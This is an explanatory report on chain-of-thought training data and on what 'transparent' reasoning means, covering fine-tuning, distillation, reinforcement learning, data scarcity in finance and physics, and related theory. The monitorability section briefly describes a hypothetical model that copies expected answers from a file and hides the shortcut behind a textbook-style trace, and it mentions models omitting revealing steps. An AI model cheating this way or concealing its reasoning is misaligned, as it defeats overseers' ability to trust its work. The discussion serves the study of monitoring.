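# Step-by-step training data for technical fields and the transparency of language-model reasoning

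## What step-by-step training data is and what transparent reasoning means

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Current models often write out intermediate steps before they answer a hard question. These steps are called the model's chain of thought. A trace is a single written chain of thought, whether a person, a model or a program wrote it. Step-by-step training data is a collection of traces used to train a model to write its own steps. Answer-only data pairs each question with only its final answer.

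A small problem from finance makes the difference concrete. A bond runs for two years, pays an annual coupon (interest) of 5 and repays its face value of 100 at the end. Investors ask a yield of 4% a year on such a bond. What is it worth today? In answer-only data, the example consists of that question and the number 101.89. A trace for the same question could read:

> The bond pays 5 after one year and 105 after two years. At a yield of 4%, the first payment is worth 5/1.04 = 4.81 today. The second is worth 105/1.04² = 97.08. The price is 4.81 + 97.08 = 101.89.

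The method is discounting. Money invested at 4% grows by a factor of 1.04 each year, so a payment due in two years is worth its amount divided by 1.04² now. The price alone does not show which method was used, and a trace records one of several that work. In another method, the coupon exceeds what the yield requires by 1 a year, and two payments of 1 are worth 1.89 today, so the price is again 100 + 1.89.

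### How a model learns from traces

There is a theoretical reason to expect written steps to help. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) draws on results about the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A single pass through a transformer can apply a fixed sequence of operations, but it struggles with a procedure whose length depends on intermediate results. Writing partial results down and reading them back loosens that limit. In an idealised setting, a transformer that may write t(n) tokens for an input of length n can simulate any computation of t(n) steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. These theoretical results describe what the architecture can compute, but not whether a given training set will get a model to compute it. There are three main ways to try to train a model to do so.

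Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given examples. It follows pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from masses of general text. For each example, the training program takes the probability the model gave to each token of the target text and adjusts the model to raise it. Formally, it minimises −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the question and the y's are the tokens to reproduce. With answer-only data, the sum runs over the few tokens of "101.89". With the trace, it also runs over the split into two payments, the exponent and the intermediate values, so the model gets a training signal on each of them. The formula has no term for correctness, so a wrong exponent in the trace trains the model towards the error just as strongly. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), who built a reasoning model for finance in *Fin-R1*, also warn that models trained only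 with supervised fine-tuning rely heavily on memorised examples.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer who has the bond question and its answer but no steps can give the question to a stronger model, collect its trace and fine-tune the student on it. This turns answer-only data into step-by-step data without anyone writing out a solution. The common safeguard is an answer filter, which keeps a trace only if its final answer matches the known one. Because the filter checks only the final answer, 101.89 in the bond example, the student can learn faults in the teacher's steps along with the method.

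Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works without written examples. The model tries problems and earns a reward when an automatic check accepts its answer. For the bond, the developer needs the question, the number 101.89 and a few lines of code to compare numbers; the model finds the steps by trial and error. Liu and colleagues use a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several attempts at the same question. If two attempts out of eight end in 101.89, those two earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful attempts are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. Training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and that of the failures less likely, in proportion to those gaps (in practice after some rescaling). If all eight attempts fail, every gap is zero and the model learns nothing from the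 question, which is one reason developers often fine-tune on some traces first. Microsoft AI (2026) says it taught its model MAI-Thinking-1 to reason during the reinforcement learning stage. For pre-training, the company says it used no synthetic data generated by language models and tried to remove AI-generated content from the sources it collected.

Reinforcement learning of this kind checks only the final answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) compare the steps to the model's internal activations, because training shapes both only through their contribution to a rewarded result. A developer who wants to judge the steps themselves can use a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a trace and not only the final answer. This model needs its own training data, typically steps that people have marked as right or wrong. Nwadike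 and colleagues cite PRM800K, a large set of such marks on solutions to mathematics problems.

### Four properties behind one word

People who call a model's reasoning transparent may mean any of four things about its traces, and the bond example is enough to distinguish them.

Readability is how well a person can follow a trace. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, call it legibility and grade it from 0, for gibberish or a language other than the user's, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. They say the grade is separate from the quality of the reasoning, so a confused trace that pursues wrong approaches can score 4 if a person can follow it. On a separate scale they grade coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a user would need to reach the same output. "Discount both payments at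 4%; the price is 101.89" is legible, but it leaves out nearly everything that someone new to discounting would need. High coverage does not indicate good reasoning either. In a multiple-choice test, a trace that discloses a random guess gets full marks for coverage because there was no reasoning to leave out.

Step correctness is whether each step of a trace is true and follows from what precedes it. Nwadike and colleagues use the word validity for nearly the same thing, and ask in addition that the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. Here is a trace for the bond that reads as smoothly as the first one:

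> The bond pays 5 after one year and 105 after two years. The first payment is worth 5/1.04 = 4.81 today. Two years at 4% make 8%, so the second is worth 105/1.08 = 97.22. The price is 4.81 + 97.22 = 102.03.

The third sentence leaves out compounding. The resulting price is too high by 0.14, or about a seventh of one percent, so an answer filter that allows half a percent for rounding would let the trace into the training set. A stricter filter would catch this error but could miss others. Suppose the correct trace also said that a bond whose coupon is above its yield must trade below face value. The price of 101.89 shows that this claim is false, but the final number would still be right, so even an exact filter would keep the trace.

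A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the model's answer. Suppose the bond question comes from a textbook that was in the pre-training data, answers included. The model may retrieve 101.89 from memory and still write out the discounting in full, because that is what solutions to such exercises look like. The trace is then unfaithful even though every step is correct, because none of the steps produced the answer. A faithful trace can also contain an error, as when a model divides by 1.08, records that it did so and gets the price wrong.

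Nobody can settle faithfulness by reading. Emmons and colleagues say that it cannot be measured directly, because researchers are not yet able to interpret a model's internal computation as a reasoning process. What researchers can do is intervene. Nwadike and colleagues describe the basic test: alter a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer moves. If someone changes 97.08 to 87.08 in the bond trace and lets the model continue from there, a model that is adding the two values should arrive at 91.89. A model that has retrieved the price from memory will probably still give 101.89. (So might a model that notices the tampering and corrects it, so the result takes some care to interpret.)

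Monitorability is how reliably an observer, either a person or another program, can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as cheating, from its trace and actions. For example, a model that prices bonds might have access to a company's files, one of which lists the expected answers. If its trace contains the line "the file gives 101.89, so I will report that", the observer can see that the model copied the answer, even though the line contains no finance. A textbook derivation in its place would hide the shortcut, although a log of the files the model opened might still reveal it. Korbak and colleagues argue that a trace can be useful for monitoring without being a complete record of the reasoning, which makes monitorability a more modest goal than full faithfulness.

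How much an observer can learn from a trace depends on the difficulty of the task. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from the propensity to do so. In a transformer, a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, because the model has no other way to feed a result from its later layers back into its earlier ones. On hard problems, some of the reasoning that matters must therefore appear in the trace, but not necessarily all of it, and future models may not write it in a form that people understand. On easy problems, the model may write out steps only because it tends to. Emmons and colleagues restrict their measurements to difficult tasks that the model solved, because a trace for an easy task may be a rationalisation after the fact. A two-year bond problem is almost certainly easy for a current model, so it is poorly suited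 to measuring faithfulness, though it helps explain what the term means.

Chain-of-thought controllability is how well a model can change the form or content of its trace when told to. A model with a lot of this control could leave revealing steps out of its trace, so OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* defines controllability as control over the trace "in ways that reduce monitorability".

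### The claim under test

Many authors who build models for technical fields claim that a shortage of step-by-step traces makes models reason worse in those fields, and that training a model on readable traces makes its reasoning transparent. Liu and colleagues, for example, make both claims about finance.

Testing the first part, which concerns accuracy, requires comparing the same model trained with and without traces. There is already some reason to doubt it, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can improve reasoning from questions and answers alone. But this method requires a model that succeeds at least occasionally and answers that a program can check. A program can check a bond price, but an opinion on whether a borrower will default within the year is much harder to score automatically.

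The second part moves from a property of the training data to a property of the trained model. How plausible this is depends on which of the four properties is meant. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce text like its examples, so readable examples should give readable output. Correct steps are less certain, because training rewards resemblance to the examples, and the examples may contain errors. The argument is weakest for faithfulness, because a model can learn to write the discounting steps in good order whether or not it uses them to reach its answer. Experiments find that a model can have some of these properties without the others.

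Demand for both correct answers and explanations is strongest in finance, where banks and insurers have to justify their numbers as well as get them right. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), describes how opaque models affect supervisors, banks and customers. Supervisors struggle to tell whether a bank complies with the rules if they cannot understand its models. The bank takes on risk when it relies on a model it does not understand. Customers may suffer unlawful discrimination that nobody detects. Different people also need different explanations. A model validator needs to know how the system behaves in general, while a rejected applicant may find it more useful to hear that they would have got the mortgage with 15% less debt.

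Regulatory terms do not match the four properties exactly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings arrived at it, and they note that the US standards institute NIST uses the two words the other way round. They also warn that explanations can be plausible but misleading, or fail to represent the model's actual decision. They are mostly discussing statistical techniques that estimate how much each input contributed to an output, but a written trace is open to the same objection.

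US bank supervisors have only recently addressed language models specifically. In April, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, excluded generative models and AI agents from the guidance announced in its *Model Risk Management* (2026). In November, it published a framework for examiners that covers them under the new federal term "Super Intelligence". The OCC (2026) ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm that a failure could do, regardless of the system's technical sophistication. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), examiners score, among other things, whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for an adverse action notice, the letter in which a lender tells an applicant why it refused credit. The framework also treats false statements about fees and rates as a compliance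 risk.

An adverse action notice also shows why a lender needs more than a readable trace. If a model rejects an applicant because of her postcode but its trace cites her debts, a letter based on that trace will be clear but give the wrong reason. For systems that act with little supervision, the concern extends to monitorability. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, says that US regulators are asking banks whether they can track and audit the decisions of AI agents. So far this is only regulatory pressure. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the November framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

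## Why worked steps are scarce in quantitative fields

Developers who want a model to show its working in bond pricing or heat flow can find questions with known answers more easily than the steps that lead to those answers. Some of those steps were never written down, and others are in files that outsiders cannot read.

### What experts leave out

Experts skip steps that they find obvious. A trader pricing the two-year bond would probably write down a formula and the price, without mentioning that the second payment combines the last coupon with the face value, because every colleague knows it. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of mathematical training data, uses the term "thought leap" for a place where a solution skips a step that the next one needs. The researchers trained a model to find and fill these gaps, then ran it on two large collections of worked solutions. It made about 709,000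 insertions in the 395,000 solutions of MetaMathQA and 1.63 million in the 859,000 of NuminaMath-CoT, or nearly two per solution in both.

Those counts depend on how accurately the model identifies missing steps. On solutions from which the researchers had removed steps, about 78% of the gaps it reported were real. Models leave gaps as well as experts, since *CHIMERA* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a synthetic dataset of the same name, lists the MetaMathQA solutions as AI-generated.

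*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured more directly what experts omit. Researchers filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the neck, then compared what they said with a full task list compiled with the help of three other surgeons. On average, the teachers left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the background knowledge and 73% of the decisions. Even with systematic prompting in interviews, experts described only 66% of the steps, up from 44%. Three surgeons teaching aloud provide limited evidence about what physicists omit on paper. Still, the high omission rate for decisions is worrying, because a learner can often reconstruct a missing line of arithmetic but not the reason for choosing one method over another.

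Even a complete solution usually does not record how someone found it. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) notes that people tend to write up a solution after solving the problem informally, and often put the conclusion before the steps that support it. The researchers tried to correct this for 50 problems by documenting the human thought process in detail, using around 3,000 tokens per solution. Models fine-tuned on these solutions were still much less accurate than models fine-tuned on the output of a reasoning model. The traces that work best in training may therefore be of a kind that people do not naturally write, even when they take the time to record their thinking.

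### Few people can write or check the steps

Specialists can fill in missing steps by hand, but this takes resources, and they also disagree about where a solution goes wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had three leading models solve physics questions in numbered steps. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions. Physicists then looked for the first false step in 174 of the 237 traces, stopping there because resources were limited.

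In a pilot for the same study, six annotators independently marked 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the trace contained an error. They agreed only 43% of the time on which step was the first false one, or 64% if a difference of one step counts as agreement. The main source of dispute was exploration, where a model tries an idea and drops it. Yeadon and colleagues decided to count false claims made during exploration as errors, but not dead ends that the model computed correctly. A process reward model needs labels that locate the first false step, so a developer who hires one physicist per trace will train it on locations that a second physicist would often dispute.

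In finance, checking an item can take more work than writing it. For this reason, *QuantEval* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) includes only 60 items on coding a trading strategy out of 1,575.

### Confidential files and contradictory sources

Some reasoning traces exist but are confidential. A bank's loan file may well contain the reasoning that a credit model ought to learn, but the bank cannot publish it. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Critical Societal Domains* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) lists confidentiality and reliance on long professional training as features that finance shares with healthcare and law. It does not measure how much material confidentiality keeps out of training sets. Engineering firms presumably guard their design calculations too, though this is an inference from finance.

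Liu and colleagues also blame the state of the data. Contract terms, regulations, economic indicators and market signals come from different places and sometimes contradict one another. In their view, this both raises the cost of preparing data and explains why good traces remain scarce in finance. The second claim is plausible, because where two sources disagree, a trace has to include a step that picks one and explains why, and the sources don't supply that step. But Liu and colleagues do not test the claim, and the way they built their own dataset fits either explanation. They drew on open datasets and on postgraduate entrance examinations from Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, where many of them work, had financial experts verify the extracted questions and answers, and used a model to generate the steps.

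### Answers without steps, and questions without one answer

Public sources often give only the answer. *Fundamentals of Physics*, a standard undergraduate textbook, prints answers to its odd-numbered problems only. *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving* (2026) could still use 1,203 of these problems to test AI, because grading final answers does not require steps. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that most benchmarks combining text and images also provide inputs and outputs but no verifiable reasoning. Benchmark authors have little reason to add steps, which are expensive to produce and unnecessary for a leaderboard. Some training sets omit them deliberately. DAPO-Math-17K has 17,398 mathematics problems with only numerical answers, which is all that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards requires.

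Other questions have no single answer to record. One engineering problem in the set that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed uses Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a part to the number of load cycles it survives. The solver has to assume a maximum number of cycles, and the answer key uses 10⁷. Because 10⁶ is an equally standard choice, a model could reason perfectly and still be marked wrong. Even a definite answer can be hard for a program to check. In *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of 1,034 university problems, about 60% of the answers are formulas, which people can write in many equivalent ways, and 9% are text. *Physics* uses a language model as the grader.

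Financial advice can also be recorded without the calculations behind it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a client with 500,000 yuan is choosing between a three-year deposit at 3.5%, compounded yearly, and a three-year government bond that pays 4% a year. The recorded answer is only a recommendation to choose the bond. Their model calculates totals of 554,359 yuan for the deposit and 560,000 for the bond, then deducts a 20% interest tax that applies to the deposit but not the bond. With two options, a trace full of worthless arithmetic has roughly an even chance of passing a filter that checks only the final answer.

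### Fifteen thousand physics problems and 1,500 traces

Li and colleagues lacked worked steps even though they could easily generate questions and answers. They wanted a model to look at a picture of a physical field, such as the temperature across a plate, and write down the formula for it. Their program started from the answer: it took one of 30 types of field, from electrostatics, heat flow, fluid dynamics, quantum mechanics and a few other areas, sampled values for the constants, and plotted the resulting formula and its slopes as heatmaps. With 500 variations of each type, this produced 15,000 problems with exactly known solutions but no steps.

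For 1,500 of them, the researchers assembled what they call gold traces. The name suggests careful work by hand, but language models wrote the text, and they had the answer for most of the process. The procedure has seven stages:

1. A model describes what the heatmaps show, such as symmetry or decay towards the edges, without seeing the formula.
2. It summarises numerical data about the field, again without the formula.
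3. It receives the formula and lists the features that the formula ought to produce.
4. It matches those features against the observations.
5. It estimates each constant from at least two kinds of evidence. In the example in the prompt, the field is about 2.5 at the centre and 0.5 at a distance of 3. If it decays as A·exp(−λr), then A is 2.5 and λ is ln(5)/3, or about 0.54.
6. It turns all this into 300 to 800 words of reasoning that end in the known formula.
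7. A validation step looks for unsupported claims and for places where the formula has leaked into the argument.

The stage 6 prompt instructs the model to make the text seem like independent reasoning from the observations. The traces are therefore reconstructions, like textbook solutions written up afterwards. An answer filter is useless on them because every trace ends in the right formula by design. According to the paper's main text, stage 2 uses only the short list of numbers that the trained model will later receive, normally fewer than ten. But the printed prompt supplies a table of 400 sampled points. If the traces quote readings from that table, the trained model learns to cite evidence it does not have.

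The researchers then tried to cover more of the 15,000 problems cheaply by prompting models to imitate or rewrite gold traces for similar fields. The new traces described visual cues that were not there, contradicted themselves and left gaps in the reasoning. Li and colleagues found these faults hard to filter out. They also report that strong closed models, particularly GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, often returned a short summary when asked for full reasoning. They eventually used GPT-5 for single observations and Grok-4 to condense long traces into the final format.

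This is good evidence that having many solved problems does not automatically produce many traces. It is weaker evidence that models cannot write traces, because Li and colleagues give no failure rate for the imitated ones, and models also wrote the gold ones, under a stricter procedure. The procedure and the checking seem to have been scarce, and the researchers describe them as resource-intensive.

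They then fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion parameters on the gold traces and tested it on 150 further problems. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the formula's form, its numerical accuracy and its character-by-character likeness to the true formula. The model scored 0.328 before fine-tuning and 0.512 after, compared with 0.474 for GPT-5.2, a closed model from 2025. A version fine-tuned on the formulas alone scored 0.024, far below the model with no fine-tuning, so something in the training had broken it. We can learn little about the value of steps from this score, because the answer-only version kept falling into loops and often never produced a formula, which counted as zero.

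The traces seem to have helped most with the form of the formula, which the fine-tuned model got right 86% of the time, up from 62%. Its constants remained poor, even though every gold trace includes a stage for deriving them. The numerical score rose from 0.385 to 0.780 when an ordinary fitting routine adjusted the constants afterwards.

### Supply by field in 2026

Mathematics has far more traces than any other field in the available counts. The sizes below for mathematics and general science come from Zhu and colleagues, who measure solution length in words.

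| Field | Dataset | Problems | Average solution length | Who wrote the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | GSM8K (2021) | 7,473 | 52 | People |
| Competition mathematics | MATH (2021) | 7,500 | 90 | People |
| Competition mathematics | NuminaMath-CoT (2024) | 859,494 | 205 | People |
| Mathematics | OpenR1-Math-220K (2025) | 225,129 | 2,625 | Model |
| Mathematics | DeepMath-103K (2025) | 103,022 | 2,959 | Model |
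| Mixed | OpenThoughts-114K (2025) | 113,957 | 3,937 | Model |
| Science, multiple choice | OpenScience, one subset (2025) | 315,579 | 1,297 | Model |
| Eight subjects, 48% mathematics | CHIMERA (2026) | 9,225 | 11,121 | Model |
| Finance | Fin-R1-Data (2025), from Liu and colleagues | 60,091 | – | Model |
| Physical fields | Gold traces (2026), from Li and colleagues | 1,500 | 300–800 | Model that had the answer |

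Worked steps are no longer scarce in mathematics. Zhu and colleagues still list a lack of long, detailed traces as one of three obstacles for open models, along with narrow coverage of fields and the cost of expert annotation. But their table includes two mathematics sets with a total of about 328,000 long traces, not adjusted for overlap. Long traces are lacking in the older collections, where a typical solution is a paragraph or less. Zhu and colleagues also say that most public reasoning data is concentrated in mathematics and code, though their table has no row for code alone.

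The finance total overstates how much worked reasoning the field has. Over half of the 60,091 entries concern basic knowledge and text generation, which Liu and colleagues describe as free of complex reasoning. About a quarter, some 15,000, are in a category that consists mainly of applied problems with explicit reasoning. The rest cover professional knowledge, including the examination questions, and financial code.

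Physics and chemistry problems are harder to count because they mostly appear in mixed collections. Multiple-choice science questions with traces are plentiful, as the 315,579 items in OpenScience show. Problems with open answers are scarcer. In CHIMERA, the seven subjects other than mathematics, including physics and chemistry, share fewer than 4,800 problems. Dedicated physics projects also use small datasets. *Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026), which trains small models to correct errors in their steps, uses 2,494 public problems from the JEE, the entrance examination for Indian engineering colleges, and adds no new human annotation. None of the datasets counted here is devoted to engineering practice, with its load assumptions and design codes.

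### Traces, good problems and checked traces

More traces do not always help, even where they are easy to get. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model that could already reason well on several of the sets in the table. Before fine-tuning, it scored 65.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Its score fell to 41.9% after fine-tuning on OpenThoughts-114K, 53.5% after OpenScience and 59.1% after DeepMath-103K, but rose to 70.1% after fine-tuning on the 9,225 problems of CHIMERA. They suspect that the difficulty of the large sets was poorly matched to a model this strong. The experiment cannot confirm this, since the sets also differ in subject matter and trace length. But the results suggest that a capable model is now limited by the supply of problems worth reasoning about rather than the supply of traces.

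A benchmark has fewer good problems than its size implies. Yeadon and colleagues started with 228 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They kept the 144 that were text-only and had exact answers, then removed those that needed recall more than reasoning, which left 99. They set 9 aside for the pilot and dropped 11 of the other 90 because the questions were ill-posed, inconsistent or open to several defensible answers. Some of these cuts were made to suit their experiment, and a developer could keep the questions with images. The answer keys are a more general problem. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed the 99 questions closely and found that 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible. An answer filter that used those keys would have discarded correct traces and kept any that made the same mistake as the key.

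Checked traces are the scarcest of all, and mathematics has much less of an advantage in them, because the large counts in the table don't show whether anyone verified the steps. Filtering traces by their final answer can miss false steps. Of Yeadon and colleagues' 237 traces, 154 reached the right answer, but 24 of those, nearly one in six, contained a false step. To find them, the team needed physicists, a structured debate between two language models, and a final ruling by the lead author, who had to set the label himself in 16 of the 24 cases.

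## How much accuracy depends on step-by-step data

Step-by-step traces are expensive to write and more expensive to check, so a developer needs to know how much they improve accuracy. A model may misprice bonds because it was trained on too few worked solutions, but also because it has too few parameters or too little finance in its pre-training data. The clearest evidence comes from theory and from small artificial tasks, where researchers can change the traces and hold everything else fixed.

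### What a trace is worth in theory

Suppose a learner must choose between two rules for pricing bonds, one that compounds interest and one that does not. The first prices a two-year bond at 101.89 and the second at 102.03. If the training data rounds prices to whole numbers, both rules give 102, and the example does not help the learner choose. A step-by-step trace with unrounded values would distinguish them, because the first rule produces an intermediate value of 97.08 and the second produces 97.22.

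Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, turn this idea into a measure. They treat a model as a rule h that maps each question x to an answer and a trace, and write h* for the correct rule. For a chosen error rate ε, they consider every rule whose answers differ from those of h* on more than a fraction ε of questions. The CoT information is

I(ε) = the minimum, over those wrong rules h, of −log P[h and h* agree on both answer and trace].

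(Strictly, it is an infimum.) The wrong rule that is hardest to catch therefore sets the value. Suppose there are |H| candidate rules, and the learner picks any rule that matches all the training answers and traces. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate will be at most ε after

m = (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

examples. The standard bound for answer-only data has ε in the denominator. Since I(ε) is never smaller than ε, the ratio I(ε)/ε gives a rough count of how many answer-only examples one trace replaces.

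In the bond example, suppose the rounded prices differ on just over 1% of questions, and the traces differ on the half of questions about bonds longer than a year. With ε at 1%, I is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, so one trace is as informative as about 69 answers. For 95% confidence, the bounds require 6 examples with traces or 369 without. If the traces differed only where the rounded prices did, I would be about 0.01 and the steps would add nothing.

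Altabaa and colleagues also proved lower bounds in terms of the same quantity and tested the theory on two systems small enough to compute I exactly. One generates bits from a weighted sum of the previous eight. The theory predicted that a trace would be worth 6 answers, and simulations gave about 5. The other is a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string and moves between a few states. The theory predicted 600, and simulations gave between 100 and 1,000. Because the values differ so much between systems, a developer can infer very little about one field from a figure measured in another.

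Longer reasoning can widen the gap between learning with traces and learning from answers only. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) prove in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that, under a mild condition on the set of rules, the number of examples needed with traces does not depend on the number of steps. With answers only, it can grow at essentially any rate, from no growth to growth proportional to the number of steps, depending on the rules. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) bounds the mistakes of a learner that sees questions one at a time, and with traces that bound does not depend on the number of steps either.

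There is also a limit to how much traces can reduce the number of training examples needed. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves one for models that choose tokens at random, as language models do. If n examples with traces are enough to reach an error of ε/24, then (40M/ε)·(1 + n) answer-only examples are enough to reach ε, where M is the number of steps. But the proof requires the learner to try every possible way to fill in the missing traces. For ten examples of 100 binary steps each, that is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. The answers may therefore contain enough information to identify the rule, even though no computer could extract it this way.

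The guarantees for traces assume that the model can learn the rule that produced them. Altabaa and colleagues give a case in which a model can match every answer but none of the traces. Training on both then guarantees nothing, although training on the answers alone would work. A developer who fine-tunes a small model on a much stronger model's traces may face a milder form of this problem.

### When only a few examples show their steps

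Real training data mixes worked solutions with bare answers. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) studied such a mixture in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, using the parity task, in which the input is a list of values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. A fraction p of the training examples show the running products, and the rest show only the final one. Researchers believe neural networks need exponentially many examples to learn parity from answers alone. The running products are easy to learn because each depends only on the previous product and the next input.

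The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on lists of 50 values. The models learned to imitate the mixture. With probability p they wrote the steps and got the answer right, and otherwise they guessed and were right half the time. At p = 0.25, this gives an accuracy of 62.5% if tokens are sampled according to their probabilities. When the program always chose the most likely token, accuracy was no better than guessing, even after more than 12 million training sequences.

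The model fails at the second token. A full trace begins with the first input value, and half the guesses also do by chance. After writing that value, the model assigns a 40% probability to continuing and 60% to stopping, so it stops. The two probabilities are equal at p = 1/3, which is where the trained transformers began to succeed.

Reinforcement learning gets past this threshold by raising the share of traces in the model's outputs. In its simplest form, the program keeps the outputs with correct answers and trains the model on them. Traces are always right and guesses are right half the time, so each round doubles the odds of a trace against a guess. Starting from p = 0.25, one round raises the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which exceeds the 1:2 needed. Starting from 5%, four rounds raise them from 1:19 to 16:19. In the experiments at p = 0.25, accuracy rose from chance to 100% within a few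 rounds, and output length grew from one value to 50. When reinforcement learning began too early, outputs grew longer but accuracy did not always improve.

Doubling the odds has no effect if they start at zero, and Tsilivis and colleagues explicitly assume that the pre-training data already contain some correct traces. They did not study traces with errors.

Tsilivis and colleagues found a similar pattern in more realistic tasks. A model learning to multiply five-digit numbers, with steps in a quarter of its training examples, went from almost 0% to 100% accuracy after the switch to reinforcement learning. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, an open model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the steps removed from 95% of the solutions. If they used all 7,473 training problems, that left about 370 step-by-step solutions. With fine-tuning alone, accuracy levelled off below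 that of a model trained on all the step-by-step solutions, but reinforcement learning quickly closed the gap. Accuracy then kept rising, and the final outputs no longer resembled the training solutions. The researchers suspect that the later gains draw on pre-training. A model that had never seen mathematics might need far more than 370 step-by-step solutions.

### Missing steps and new problems

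Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, asked whether models trained on answers can handle problems of a size they have not seen. They trained models on small and large versions of three tasks, then tested them on a size in between. They trained small transformers from scratch to count the paths through a row of positions with some steps forbidden, and to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. For the third task, recovering equations from data and using them to calculate a value, they fine-tuned an existing language model.

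| Task | Training sizes | New size | Answers only: familiar → new | With steps: familiar → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting paths | 20 and 40 positions | 30 | 0.83 → 0.21 | 1.00 → 0.81 |
| Longest increasing subsequence | 4 and 16 numbers | 10 | 0.97 → 0.14 | 0.995 → 0.75 |
| Equations, simpler | 2 and 4 variables, 1 equation | 3 variables, 1 equation | 0.49 → 0.126 | 0.95 → 0.905 |
| Equations, harder | 2 variables with 1 equation, 4 with 3 | 3 variables, 2 equations | 0.39 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.959 |

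Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to a shortcut. A model can recognise whether a list has 4 or 16 numbers and learn separate patterns for each length, so it has no pattern for a list of 10. Traces make the shortcut less useful because the first ten steps of a 16-number problem are the same as the steps of a 10-number problem. This explanation also limits the result, since traces would not help in this way with a list of 30 numbers.

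Two claims in the paper are stronger than its evidence. According to the abstract, answer-only models were nearly perfect on familiar problems, but they scored below 0.5 on the equation tasks. The paper also gives the size of its largest training set variously as 30,000, 100,000 and 10 million examples, which makes it hard to assess the claim that no amount of answer-only data closes the gap.

Wang and colleagues also deleted steps at random, an experiment more useful to people who write traces. Accuracy on new sizes fell as they deleted more steps. With 1,000 to 10,000 training examples, accuracy was 0.55 to 0.75 with complete traces and below 0.4 with sparser ones. In the equation tasks, accuracy on new problems was about 0.95 in both versions when traces restated the relevant values before each step. Without this repetition, which experts tend to leave out, accuracy fell to 0.558 in the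 simpler version and 0.126 in the harder one.

### Which traces help

*Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Prasad, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of the same model trained with and without traces. The researchers rewrote the GSM8K training solutions in 14 formats and fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, an open model, on each. To test whether good traces make a task simpler to learn, they measured the task's intrinsic dimensionality, which is the smallest number of trainable parameters with which the model reaches a set accuracy on the training problems (here 63%). They found this number by freezing the model, attaching small trainable matrices (a method called LoRA) and varying the size of the matrices.

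| Solution format | Average tokens | Parameters needed (millions) | GSM8K test accuracy | Harder variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 9 | 5,246 | 14.9% | 6.2% |
| Answer plus filler text | 23 | 2,730 | 16.5% | 7.2% |
| One or two sentences | 94 | 3.92 | 59.0% | 29.0% |
| The same with 8 irrelevant steps | 879 | 1,969 | 23.0% | 10.2% |
| Free-form, from Gemma-3 27B | 222 | 2.05 | 67.5% | 38.2% |
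| Free-form, from Gemini 2.5 Flash | 651 | 2.55 | 66.7% | 35.5% |
| Program that a computer runs | 189 | 1.49 | 62.8% | 43.4% |

On this task, the model clearly does worse without step-by-step data. Adding a sentence or two of explanation raises accuracy from 15% to 59%, while filler text barely helps, so the gain does not come from the extra tokens alone. When trained only on answers, the model needs essentially its full capacity to fit the training problems and still fails on the test, which suggests memorisation. Letting a computer run the calculation gives the best results on the harder variants, some of which use more difficult arithmetic.

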